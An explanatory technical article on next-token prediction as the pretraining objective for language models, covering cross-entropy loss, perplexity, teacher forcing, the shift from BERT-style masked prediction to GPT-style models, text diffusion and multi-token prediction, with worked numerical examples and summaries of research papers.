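# Next-token prediction as the pretraining objective, and what it implies for how language models behave

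## What does next-token prediction train a model to do?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Tokens are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Developers first train the network on a very large body of text. At each position, they adjust its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that it would give slightly more probability to the token that actually came next. This is called next-token prediction, and the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families of models all start with it.

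Many people believe that next-token prediction produces models that imitate or simulate the people in the data and have no goals of their own. Many also believe that a model trained to predict human text cannot become more capable than the humans who wrote it. Both claims depend on what the training objective rewards, which can be stated exactly.

Next-token prediction on a broad body of text is only the first phase of training, called pretraining. It produces a base model, which continues any text it is given. Developers then turn the base model into an assistant or agent through post-training, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Large Language Models*, split into two stages. The first, instruction tuning, keeps the next-token objective but applies it to good responses to instructions. The second usually involves reinforcement learning. The model produces outputs, people or programs score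 them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely, so success is no longer measured by how well the model matches a body of text.

### The loss

The last layer of the network gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, or logit. A function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p(token i) = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

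Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", scores of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The loss at that position is minus the logarithm of whatever probability went to the word that actually follows. If it is "all", the loss is −log₂ 0.44, or about 1.18 bits; if it had been "that", the loss would have been 3.64. The average over all positions is the cross-entropy loss. (Training code normally uses natural logarithms, which rescales every figure by the same constant and changes nothing else.)

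Predicting one token at a time may look like a narrow task, but the chain rule of probability makes it equivalent to modelling whole texts. The probability of any sequence factors into next-token probabilities:

p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the model with the lowest total next-token loss is also the model that gives the highest probability to the corpus. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) point out in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that some next-token predictor can therefore represent any given distribution over sequences, including the text of people who plan before they write. Whether training on a per-token loss will find a predictor that plans is a separate question, and it is disputed.

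### Why the honest forecast wins

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, ask what might follow "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully". Suppose (the numbers are invented) that in the relevant kind of text the next word is "blue" 70% of the time, "clear" 20% and "green" 10%, and that a model assigns these words probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%.

| Next word | True probability p | Model's probability q | Model's loss, −log₂ q | Loss if q were equal to p |
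|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.515 |
| clear | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.737 | 2.322 |
| green | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.322 | 3.322 |
| Average, weighted by p | | | 1.280 | 1.157 |

A model that gave the true probabilities would do worse than this one whenever "clear" or "green" turned up. It would more than make up for that on "blue", and its average loss would be 1.157 bits against 1.280. No other set of probabilities does better than 1.157. To see why, add and subtract the same term in the formula for the expected loss:

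−Σ p log q = −Σ p log p + Σ p log(p/q)

The left side is the cross-entropy. The first term on the right is the entropy of the data, the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows the true probabilities. It does not contain q, so training can reduce only the last term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the model to the data, which is 0.123 bits here. The divergence is never negative. Since ln x is at most x − 1, the sum Σ p ln(q/p) is at most Σ p(q/p − 1) = Σ q − Σ p = 0, with equality only when q equals p for every word. So only the true conditional distribution minimizes the expected loss.

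Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper, and many natural-looking rules are not. Suppose a rule scored the model by the probability it gave to the word that came. Reporting the true probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 would then score 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54 on average, while putting everything on "blue" would score 0.7. Counting correct first guesses isn't strictly proper either, because the score depends only on which word the model ranks first. Log loss penalises overconfidence. With all the probability on "blue", the loss is zero 70% of the time and −log 0, or infinity, the other 30%, so the expected loss is infinite. A softmax over finite scores never outputs an exact zero, so a real model's loss stays finite, but a model that gave 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 would still average about 2.01 bits. That is much higher than the loss of the hedging model in the table,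 even though both models rank the same word first.

The same result shows up in the individual training updates. When "blue" comes next, gradient descent pushes its score up in proportion to 1 − q, where q is the probability the model gave "blue". When another word comes next, it pushes the score down in proportion to q. If "blue" comes next 70% of the time, the average push is 0.7(1 − q) − 0.3q = 0.7 − q, which is zero when q = 0.7. No single example contains the number 0.7, since each contains only one next word. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (Teoh, 2026) separates this training signal into the model's own prediction error, which shrinks as models grow and train for longer, and the noise from using one sampled word in place of the whole distribution. The noise averages to zero, but neither scale nor further training removes it.

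The expected loss weights each context by how often it occurs in the training data. A bad prediction in a rare context therefore adds very little to the loss, and a prediction in a context that never occurs adds nothing, however strange it is. So the theorem determines the ideal prediction only for contexts that occur in the data, and even there a finite network trained on finite text will miss it by some margin.

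### Perplexity

Researchers often report the loss as perplexity, which is 2 raised to the cross-entropy in bits. The model in the table has a perplexity of 2^1.280, or about 2.43, which means its average uncertainty is equivalent to an even choice among 2.43 words. The lowest achievable perplexity in that example is 2.23. Jurafsky and Martin warn that perplexities are hard to compare between models that split text into tokens differently, because perplexity is based on the average loss per token.

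In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal record of this measure and proposed it as a basis for common limits on AI development. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* puts the logarithm of perplexity at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. The test text was a fixed snapshot of the company's own code, held out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, so the figures do not measure how well the models predict English.

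Each of these numbers is a cross-entropy, the sum of an entropy and a divergence, and nobody knows how much each part contributes. Pachocki, quoted in Mint's *Explained*, says that a loss of zero is presumably impossible, that the inherent entropy of the data is unknown, and that progress will appear to slow as models approach it. In the Walden Pond example we knew the entropy because the probabilities were invented. For real text we can measure only the total, so a fall from 0.91 to 0.8 could be a modest part of the remaining error or most of it.

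Perplexity also captures little of what changes after pretraining. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together on OpenAI's graph, although almost three years separate them. One of Pachocki's own caveats is that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, makes models drastically more capable without lowering their perplexity.

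### Faithful to what?

The "true distribution" in the mathematics is the distribution of the text, which is not the same as the truth about the world. Suppose 60% of the passages that open with a certain question go on to give a popular wrong answer. The model that minimises loss then gives that answer a probability of 60%, and a model that always gave the right answer would score worse. Jurafsky and Martin attribute language models' tendency to state falsehoods to this gap, since nothing in the training algorithm enforces correctness. *Simulators*, an online essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, distinguishes being correct from being realistic, since a realistic prediction of a person who is likely to be mistaken includes the mistake.

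Knowing facts about a text's subject often helps a model predict the text. Jurafsky and Martin's examples include "The square root of 4 is" and "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is", where a model that has learned the fact gets a lower loss than one that hasn't. But training also teaches the model other regularities in the text. From enough sentences like their next example, "The professor said that he", a model may learn to associate professors with men.

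Next-token prediction does not directly reward usefulness either. Given a question, a base model may answer it, list further questions, or continue a story in which someone asked it, because all of these occur in real documents. Developers have some control over what the model learns because they choose its training documents. They filter web pages with classifiers that favour text resembling Wikipedia or books, and they remove duplicates. These choices change the distribution that the model learns to match, but the loss still rewards matching it.

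### Real text in training, its own text in use

During pretraining, the model predicts each token from the real preceding text, not from its own earlier predictions. This is called teacher forcing. Suppose a document contains "So long and thanks for all", but after "So long and thanks for" the model gave most of its probability to "the". The error adds to the loss, and the model still makes its next prediction from "So long and thanks for all". A single sentence therefore provides many separate training examples. *Simulators* splits "The answer is a question" into four, such as predicting "answer" from "The" and "is" from "The answer". No prediction depends on the model's output for another, so a modern network can compute all the predictions for a passage at once.

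When a model is used to generate text, it continues from its own output rather than from real text. A program draws one token according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the input, and runs the model again, until it draws a token that marks the end or reaches a length limit. The resulting text is called a rollout. The training loss does not determine how the program should draw tokens. Always taking the likeliest token gives generic and repetitive text, while drawing strictly by the model's probabilities produces too many odd words from the long tail of unlikely ones. So developers commonly divide the model's scores by a number, called the temperature, before the softmax. With a temperature below 1, the user reads text drawn from a sharper distribution than the one training produced. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44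 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95.

When it generates text, a model trained only to continue human text must continue its own, including any mistakes, and one early error can lead to more. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes this mismatch, which is usually called exposure bias. Bachmann and Nagarajan give the standard calculation, in which a 1% chance of error at each token makes the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or more than 86%.

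That figure is less alarming than it looks, because it counts any departure from a single correct response as a failure, and most requests have many acceptable answers. Bachmann and Nagarajan add that it concerns only how reliably a model executes an answer. A model with a 1% error rate at each step has learned the task rather well, and a procedure that checks the output and backtracks could recover a good response from it.

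*Simulators* stresses a less obvious consequence of teacher forcing, which is that pretraining involves no rollouts. The document is already written, so the next input is the same whatever probabilities the model assigns at the current position. Training therefore never scores a prediction by its effect on later text, let alone on the world. Much of the argument over whether a pure predictor could have goals starts from this fact.

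### From Shannon's guessing game to GPT

Claude Shannon studied this kind of prediction in people long before language models were trained on it. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), he had a person guess an unfamiliar passage letter by letter. After each wrong guess he supplied the right letter, so the guesser always continued from the true text, as a model does under teacher forcing. In one passage of 129 letters and spaces, the guesser got 89 right. Most of the errors came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the line of thought could branch.

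Shannon saw that good prediction amounts to compression. If each correctly guessed letter is replaced with a dash, an exact twin of the guesser could rebuild the original text by making the same guesses. (Pachocki likewise treats "compressor" and "predictor" as equivalent.) In a further experiment, the guesser kept trying until he or she found the right letter, and Shannon used the number of tries to bound the entropy of English. With 100 preceding letters known, the first guess was right 80 times in 100, and the bounds on the entropy were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, compared with 4.76 if all 27 symbols were equally likely. Shannon acknowledged considerable sampling error in these figures.

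Engineers automated the game by counting words. An n-gram model estimates the probability of the next word from how often it followed the previous one or few words in a corpus. In a set of restaurant queries that Jurafsky and Martin use, "want" follows 827 of the 2,533 occurrences of "i", so its estimated probability after "i" is 0.33. Longer contexts would predict better, but most long word sequences occur only once or never, and even the web is too small to supply counts for entire sentences. A word pair missing from the counts gets a probability of zero, and if it appears in the test text, the loss is infinite. Researchers spent decades on smoothing methods that move a little probability to unseen pairs.

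Neural networks removed the need for exact matches. From the early 2000s, researchers trained networks that represent words as vectors, so that what a model learns about one context carries over to similar ones. By 2015, recurrent networks, which read text in order and carry a running summary forward, could write pseudo-Shakespeare letter by letter. The speakers were plausible, but the text made very little sense. In 2018, OpenAI built its first GPT on the transformer, a 2017 network design that handles long contexts far better. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, and GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input. The scoring rule stayed the same throughout, but the networks grew, and the context went from a word or two to tens of thousands. The amount of text grew too. Shannon's main experiment used a hundred fifteen-letter samples from a biography of Jefferson, while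 Dolma, an open training corpus, holds three trillion tokens.

In 2018 it was not yet clear that next-token prediction would become the dominant pretraining objective. Google's BERT, which appeared the same year as the first GPT, learned by masked prediction, filling in hidden words using the text on both sides.

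## Why did next-token prediction displace masked prediction?

Masked prediction repeatedly gave better results than next-token prediction when developers fine-tuned a model on a single task, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative. Even so, nobody built a giant BERT. Yi Tay gives several reasons in *What happened to BERT & T5?*, and other researchers have added more. Some concern the objective itself, while others concern the network design that came with it or what researchers happened to want from language models around 2020.

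### Filling in the blanks

In the sentence "The river was frozen, so we walked across it", a next-token model has to predict "frozen" from "The river was", which many words could follow. BERT predicts it from the whole sentence with that one word blanked out, and "so we walked across it" makes the answer nearly certain.

In each step of BERT's training, a program picks 15% of the tokens in a passage at random. It replaces most of them with a blank marker, swaps a few for random tokens and leaves a few unchanged, because real text contains no blanks and the network must also cope with ordinary words. The network reads the altered passage and predicts the original token at each picked position. The loss is the usual cross-entropy, but only the picked positions count:

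loss = −Σ_{i in M} log p(xᵢ | altered passage)

Here M is the set of picked positions. If a passage has five tokens and the program blanks the first and third, the network receives (blank, x₂, blank, x₄, x₅) and the loss has two terms.

The two objectives also call for different kinds of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer moves information between positions. A GPT-style model uses causal attention, in which each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Otherwise the model could read the next token instead of predicting it. BERT can use bidirectional attention, in which every position draws on every other, because blanks have replaced the tokens it has to predict.

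T5, which Google introduced in 2019, turned blank-filling into a writing task called span corruption. A program removes short runs of tokens, averaging three tokens each and totaling 15% of the text, and replaces each run with a numbered marker. The river sentence might become "The river was (1) we walked (2) it". The first half of the network, the encoder, reads this with bidirectional attention. The second half, the decoder, then writes "(1) frozen, so (2) across", one token at a time from left to right. T5's decoder is therefore also a next-token predictor, but the text it predicts is a list of missing pieces. Tay regards span corruption as more a way of rearranging data than a new objective, and points out that it can also train an ordinary GPT-style network.

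### How many tokens carry loss

Tay mainly criticizes masking for its low "loss exposure". From a 500-token passage, a next-token model learns from nearly 500 predictions, while BERT learns from about 75. Both models process the whole passage, so BERT gets much less training signal for its computation.

This handicap is inherent to masked prediction, but counting tokens exaggerates it. Developers can mask more than 15% of tokens, although each extra mask removes context that the other predictions could have used. In *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) tried rates from 20% to 50% and found that the best one depended on model size and the task.

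Their experiment also shows how low exposure affects training. They trained 38 models of 210 million to 1 billion parameters on the same text, using masked prediction, next-token prediction or one after the other. They then fine-tuned the models on 12 datasets, in more than 15,000 runs. At 610 million parameters, the next-token models were ahead for roughly the first 10,000 of 42,000 steps on classifying passages and answering questions, and for about 20,000 steps on document retrieval. The masked models then caught up and often overtook them. Low exposure slowed masked training early on but did not limit its final performance. A slow start is still a serious disadvantage for a developer who has more text than computing power.

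### Writing text and following prompts

BERT predicts tokens only at the positions it is given, so anyone using it to write would have to decide in advance how many blanks to supply. Its predictions for those blanks also can't be multiplied together to get the probability of the whole passage, whereas next-token predictions can, by the chain rule. These limitations come from BERT's design more than from masking in general, since T5, which was also pretrained with masking, can write an answer of any length.

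T5, however, has learned to write missing pieces of a text, and it needs further training before it will continue one naturally. Tay describes how Google prepared the T5 model that it then fine-tuned on instructions to make Flan-T5. After a trillion tokens of span corruption, Google trained the model on another 100 billion tokens of next-token prediction, in which it learned to predict the rest of a text from its opening.

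The difference mattered more once researchers wanted one model for every task. To use BERT, a developer normally had to attach a small classifier and fine-tune the model on labelled examples for each new task. GPT-2 showed in 2019 that a next-token model could attempt a task from a written prompt alone, and GPT-3 extended this in 2020 to prompts containing worked examples, a technique called few-shot prompting. For example, a user can write several English sentences, each followed by its French translation, and then add a new English sentence. The most likely continuation is the French translation of that sentence, so the model translates it without any change to its weights.

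Prompting suits next-token models because they were pretrained to continue a text from its beginning, which is what users want them to do with a prompt. A user can get a span-corruption model to continue a prompt by putting a gap at the end, but this differs from most of the model's training, and Tay calls the result a little awkward. Tay attributes BERT's decline largely to the move from single-task models to general ones between 2018 and 2021, and doubts that denoising (a general term for repairing corrupted text) had much to do with it. If researchers had still wanted a separate classifier for each task, BERT would have remained a good fit.

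### Reusing earlier computation

Next-token models also need less computation to generate text. Under causal attention, adding a token to the end of a text doesn't change what the network computed for the earlier tokens. A program can store those intermediate results in a key-value cache and process only the new token. Under bidirectional attention, each new token changes the results at every position, so the network must recompute them all. Generating 1,000 tokens one by one from scratch means processing about 1,000 positions with the cache, and 1 + 2 + … + 1,000, or 500,500, without it.

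(The saving in attention is smaller than these counts suggest, because each new token must still draw on all the stored ones.)

The cache depends on causal attention, not on the loss. T5 was trained with span corruption, but its decoder has causal attention and can use a cache in the same way. Caching was therefore a good reason to prefer GPT over BERT for generating text, but a weak reason to prefer next-token prediction over span corruption.

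### The ranking changed after fine-tuning

In 2022 a large experiment tested these choices side by side. Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, compared three kinds of network:

- a causal decoder, which is the GPT design;
- a non-causal decoder, which reads the prompt with bidirectional attention and then writes causally;
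- an encoder-decoder, which is the T5 design.

They trained each kind with span corruption and with a form of next-token prediction, making six models. The decoders had 4.8 billion parameters and the encoder-decoders 11 billion, which made the computation roughly equal. Every model processed 168 billion tokens. The causal next-token model had a loss on all of them, while the masked models had a loss on about 18%.

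Immediately after pretraining, the causal decoder did best at zero-shot tasks, which are given as a prompt with no worked examples. On the broader of two benchmark collections, it averaged 44.2% accuracy, against 43.5% for the non-causal decoder, 39.9% for the encoder-decoder and 32.9% for guessing. On the other collection, all three scored close to chance. This round included only models trained on next-token prediction, because masking alone doesn't produce a model that can take prompts.

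They then fine-tuned all the models on 13 billion tokens of varied tasks written as prompts, a forerunner of today's instruction tuning. After this, the encoder-decoder trained with span corruption came first, and the non-causal decoder trained the same way was a close second on the broader collection. Masking helped only networks that could look in both directions, and the causal decoder trained with span corruption did much worse.

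That result makes the later dominance of next-token prediction look less inevitable, because developers now fine-tune almost every model they release. But the benchmarks measured accuracy on set tasks, and Wang, Roberts and colleagues warned that the winning model might not suit open-ended writing, which is much of what people now use language models for. They also found that developers could switch objectives partway through training. Starting from a next-token model reduced the tokens needed for good masked prediction by a factor of 3.3, while starting from a masked model reduced those needed for good next-token prediction by a factor of only 1.6. They advised pretraining on next-token prediction, then adding a period of masked training before fine-tuning.

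The wide adoption of next-token prediction has since made it harder to replace. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, call it impractical to replace next-token models with a masked alternative today, partly because developers have built their training and serving systems around next-token prediction. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, point out that researchers arrived at the standard training settings by tuning next-token models, so a comparison that uses the same settings for both sides may be unfair to the alternative.

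Some general-purpose models are also still trained with a form of masking. In fill-in-the-middle training, a program cuts a passage out of a document, moves it to the end and marks where it came from. The model learns to write the passage from the text on both sides of the gap, using the ordinary next-token loss. Tay says this is especially common in models for code, since programmers often want to insert something into an existing file.

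### Encoders still benefit from masking

Many uses of language models don't involve writing. A search engine may use vectors to represent documents, and a hospital may want software that assigns codes to clinical notes. For such tasks, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that masked prediction generally gave better results. Its advantage was largest in answering questions by locating a passage in a text, and was also clear in classifying whole passages. The gap in retrieval narrowed as models grew. Next-token models matched masked models at labelling individual words, such as names of people and places, and beat them at 610 million parameters.

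Training with next-token prediction first and masked prediction second worked best. With a fixed number of steps, using next-token prediction for the first quarter and masking for the rest reliably beat masking alone. This order makes sense given the learning curves, since the model learns quickly at first from next-token prediction, and masking then teaches it to use context from both sides. When the researchers had extra computation to continue training an existing model, masked training gave better results if they started from a next-token model than from a masked one.

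Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, tried a similar sequence on existing encoders. They took French and English models trained with masking, switched them to causal attention and next-token prediction on biomedical text, and then returned to masking for a tenth as long. The control models were trained on the same text but used masking throughout. The detour raised average scores by 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points on eight French tasks and by 0.3 to 0.8 on eleven English ones. The pair think the English gain was smaller because the original English model had probably already been trained on biomedical text.

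To find the cause, they froze the lowest eight layers of a 22-layer French model during the detour, so that those layers couldn't change, and the benefit disappeared. It remained when they froze the middle layers instead. They also hid one medical fact in a long document and tested whether its presence could be detected from the encoder's summary vector. The detour models got 62.2% right, against 51.6% for the controls, and their lead was greatest when the fact was in the middle of the document. Touchent and de la Clergerie link this to loss exposure, since next-token training gives a signal at every position while masking skips most of them. The gains on ordinary tasks are modest and come from text in one field, but the freezing experiment is good evidence that next-token training left something useful in the lower layers.

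### Turning masked prediction into a generator

BERT is trained with 15% of the text missing, so it never learns to generate text from scratch. Text diffusion models remove that restriction by varying how much text is missing during training, up to all of it. They are named after image generators that start with random noise and remove it over many steps. In the most common text version, the noise consists of blanks.

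For each training passage, a program draws a masking rate t at random between 0 and 1 and blanks each token with probability t. Sometimes almost everything is visible and sometimes almost nothing. The network uses bidirectional attention to predict the blanked tokens, and the standard loss is

average of (1/t) · Σ_{blanked i} −log p(xᵢ | partly blanked passage)

The factor 1/t gives this loss a precise meaning. In a passage of L tokens, the patterns with exactly k blanks receive a total weight of

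∫₀¹ C(L, k) · t^(k−1) · (1 − t)^(L−k) dt = 1/k

where C(L, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens out of L. Dividing by k turns the sum over blanks into an average. The whole loss is therefore the average loss on one blank when L tokens are hidden, plus the average when L − 1 are hidden, and so on down to one. That is the expected cost of revealing the passage one token at a time in a random order.

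The chain rule works in any order, so each order σ gives the passage a valid probability p_σ(x). If the model picked its order at random, the probability of the passage would be the average of these. Because −log is a convex function,

−log (average of p_σ(x)) ≤ average of −log p_σ(x)

The training loss is the right-hand side, an upper bound on the model's real loss. Researchers can't tell from the bound alone how far below it the real loss lies. A next-token model predicts tokens in only one order, so its loss is exact.

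The program generates text by starting with a prompt followed by a row of blanks. The network predicts all the blanks at once. The program keeps some predictions, usually the most confident, leaves the other positions blank, and repeats the process until no blanks remain. If it keeps 20 tokens per pass, it needs a twentieth as many passes as a next-token model. Each pass requires more arithmetic, but this adds little time when a chip serves a single user, because the chip spends most of its time fetching the model's weights from memory.

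### New Angeles

The speed comes at a price. Suppose the next two words must name a city, and "New York" and "Los Angeles" are equally likely. A perfect model gives the first blank a probability of 0.5 for "New" and 0.5 for "Los", and the second 0.5 for "York" and 0.5 for "Angeles". If the program fills both blanks in the same pass, it draws each word without regard to the other:

| | York | Angeles |
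|---|---|---|
| **New** | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **Los** | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Half of the results are "New Angeles" or "Los York". Better training would not help, because every probability the network gave was correct. Two separate lists of probabilities don't contain information about which words go together. With ten equally likely cities whose names share no words, 90% of the results would be mismatched.

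A next-token model avoids the problem by drawing "Los" first and then predicting the second word with "Los" in view. A diffusion model can do the same by filling one blank per pass, but then it loses its speed, so developers compromise. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that tokens updated in the same step cannot take account of one another, which sometimes causes local inconsistencies. DiffusionGemma's sampler limits uncertainty when it selects tokens, so it can fill in many predictable words together while leaving a choice like the one between cities for a later pass. In the basic masked version, a word stays fixed once revealed. DiffusionGemma starts from random tokens instead of blanks and can replace a token it has already written, which gives it a chance to repair "Los York" once both words are visible.

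### The cost of learning every order

For some time the main objection to text diffusion was that training took too much computation. A widely quoted study by Nie and colleagues found that masked diffusion needed about 16 times as much as next-token prediction to reach the same loss. In *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained about 1,700 models to find out how much of that gap came from the way it was measured and from outdated designs.

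They first scored their diffusion models by the upper bound, as the earlier study had done, and got a multiple of 17.8. They then scored the same models by the exact probability they give to text when they reveal the most confident token first, which is how people normally run them. That alone reduced the multiple to 12.8. They next switched to block diffusion, in which the model writes short blocks from left to right and uses masking only within each block. Using separate parts of the network for the finished text and the unfinished block saved more.

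| Diffusion model | Training computation relative to next-token prediction |
|---|---|
| Whole sequence, scored by the bound | 17.8 |
| Whole sequence, scored exactly | 12.8 |
| Blocks of 32 tokens | 9.6 |
| Blocks of 32, separate encoder and decoder | 7.8 |
| Blocks of 8, separate encoder and decoder | 4.6 |
| Blocks of 4, separate encoder and decoder | 3.0 |

Smaller blocks bring the model closer to writing from left to right, and a block of one token would be next-token prediction. Computing loss on fewer tokens probably explains only part of the gap. With masking rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, half of the tokens contribute to the loss on average, which might suggest a factor of about two (a rough guess, since loss doesn't fall in proportion to the number of predictions). The rest may come from the difficulty of the task, since a full diffusion model has to predict any token from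 any subset of the others, while a next-token model is trained on only one order. Moving to blocks improved the result, though it roughly doubled the computation in each training step. Wang, He and colleagues take this improvement as evidence that some left-to-right bias helps a model learn language.

All these models had at most 2.1 billion parameters, so the multiples could differ at the scale of commercial systems. The multiples are also for diffusion with blanks. For diffusion with random tokens, the kind of noise DiffusionGemma uses, Wang, He and colleagues cite a multiple of 23 from *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026).

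### Does masking win when text runs out?

Those comparisons assume a steady supply of fresh text. Computing power is growing faster than the stock of good human writing, so developers may increasingly train on the same documents many times. A next-token model trained this way eventually starts to memorise them. When Chen and colleagues trained a 150-million-parameter model on 75 million tokens, it performed best after 16 passes and then got steadily worse on new text.

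Two papers from 2025 argued that diffusion models have a large advantage when training data is limited. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues trained 100 models of each kind on 25 to 100 million tokens, for up to 800 passes over the data. The next-token models were ahead at first, but with 100 million tokens their best loss was 3.71, after 50 passes, while the diffusion models reached 3.55 after 500 passes and were still improving. Ni and colleagues saw the same crossover with larger models. Their billion-parameter diffusion model did about as well with 500 million distinct tokens as a next-token model did with 1.5 billion.

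Both teams attributed diffusion's advantage to the variety that masking creates. A next-token model gets the same prediction problems from a document on every pass, while a diffusion model gets new blanks each time. Prabhudesai and colleagues tested this explanation by also training next-token models on shuffled versions of the text. With 16 different orders, the loss after 100 passes approached that of diffusion. Neither team claimed that diffusion has an advantage when text is plentiful. Prabhudesai and colleagues estimated that each time the available text doubles, diffusion needs about 4.5 times as much computation to match next-token prediction.

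Other researchers suspected that the next-token models had simply lacked protection against memorising. Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, trained 0.6-billion-parameter models for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens and averaged their accuracy on six benchmarks. The plain next-token model scored 46.83 and the diffusion model 48.08. A next-token model trained with random parts of its input hidden scored 47.98, so almost all of the diffusion model's gain came from hiding parts of the input rather than from the diffusion loss. A next-token model with dropout, an old technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, scored highest at 51.30.

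This seems to contradict the earlier work, because Prabhudesai and colleagues had also tried dropout and masked inputs on next-token models and found no benefit. Part of the explanation may be that they applied dropout in the attention layers, where Gao and colleagues also saw little improvement on benchmarks. The dropout that helped was in the feed-forward network, the other main component of each layer. The two results on masked inputs are harder to reconcile, though the teams hid tokens in different ways and trained for different lengths of time.

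*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) then tested weight decay, which discourages memorising by pulling the network's weights towards zero. With the usual setting, 257-million-parameter models trained on 100 million tokens reproduced diffusion's earlier advantage, with a loss of 3.60 for diffusion and 3.88 for next-token prediction. With much stronger weight decay, the losses were 3.48 for diffusion and 3.42 for next-token prediction. Results were also close at two other sizes.

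The diffusion loss of 3.48 is an upper bound, so next-token prediction's 3.42 is not clearly better. In experiments by Wang, He and colleagues, the bound was about 2% above the exact loss, judging from their fitted curves. A correction of that size would lower 3.48 to 3.41. This is only a rough guide because their models and data were different, but the two methods look about equal once both have adequate protection against memorising. Most of the advantage reported for diffusion in 2025 seems to have come from weak settings for the next-token models.

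Masking can still improve next-token models. Xu and colleagues added a second training loss, computed on a randomly masked version of each passage, and the models predicted new text better at every size tested, even with strong weight decay. The researchers estimate that the gain is equivalent to having 1.3 times as much distinct text. The finished model still generates text one token at a time and keeps its cache, so a developer who is short of data can get some of the benefit of masking without switching to diffusion.

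### Where text diffusion stands

Developers now sell and release diffusion models mainly for their speed. Google DeepMind made DiffusionGemma by converting a finished next-token model, Gemma 4, using less than 10% as many training tokens as the original needed. DiffusionGemma works on blocks of 256 tokens and completes each in about 12 passes. According to The Decoder's *Google's new open model DiffusionGemma generates text from noise*, Google measured 1,107 tokens per second in its own tests, against 303 for a Gemma 4 of the same size, but DiffusionGemma scored lower on every quality test.

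Diffusion's speed advantage is greatest when a chip serves one person. A company with many simultaneous users can process their requests together, which keeps the chip busy even with a next-token model. Diffusion therefore suits voice assistants, code editors and models on a personal computer better than it suits a large chatbot service.

Inception's *Introducing Mercury 2.5* calls Mercury 2.5 the most capable commercial diffusion model and probably the largest diffusion language model ever trained. The company compares its quality to that of GPT-5.6 Luna on a low setting, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are their makers' cheaper, less capable models.

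DiffusionGemma can still write one token at a time, with only a small loss of quality compared with the original Gemma 4. Google DeepMind suggests that a service could use this slower mode for difficult requests and the fast parallel mode for urgent ones.

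## Does predicting several tokens at once work better?

Multi-token prediction is a smaller change than diffusion. The model still learns to predict the next token, but from the same position it also learns to predict a few tokens after that one. These extra predictions clearly make text generation faster. Whether they also improve the model depends on its size and the task, and in several comparisons they made small models worse.

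The training loss is a weighted sum:

total loss = L₀ + λ · (1/K) · (L₁ + L₂ + … + L_K)

Here L₀ is the ordinary next-token loss, L_k is the cross-entropy loss for the token k places beyond the next one, K is the number of extra tokens, and λ sets the weight of their losses. In "So long and thanks for all", the predictions made after "So long" are scored on "and" for L₀, "thanks" for L₁ and "for" for L₂.

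### Parallel heads and sequential modules

Predicting several tokens at once is an older idea than large language models, but the best-known case for it is *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, 2024). Its network has one large trunk and several heads. Each head is a single transformer layer that uses the trunk's output to predict the token at a different later position. The heads work in parallel, without access to one another's predictions, so those predictions may not fit together. For example, if "New York" and "Los Angeles" are both plausible, the heads may produce "New Angeles".

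The Chinese developer DeepSeek arranged the predictions in sequence instead (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). An extra module takes the trunk's output at the current position, joins it to the vector for the real next token, and passes the result through one transformer layer to predict the token after that. A second module could use this output to predict one token further ahead. To predict "thanks" in the example, a parallel head uses only "So long", while DeepSeek's module also uses "and". DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and used only one extra module. Its λ was 0.3 for the first 10 trillion training tokens and 0.1 for the remaining 4.8 trillion.

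### Why later tokens are harder to predict

A parallel head has to predict a token without knowing the tokens between it and the context. In the city example, its loss on the second word is at least one bit, but the loss can fall to zero if the first word is given. In general, extra context can lower the best achievable loss but can't raise it.

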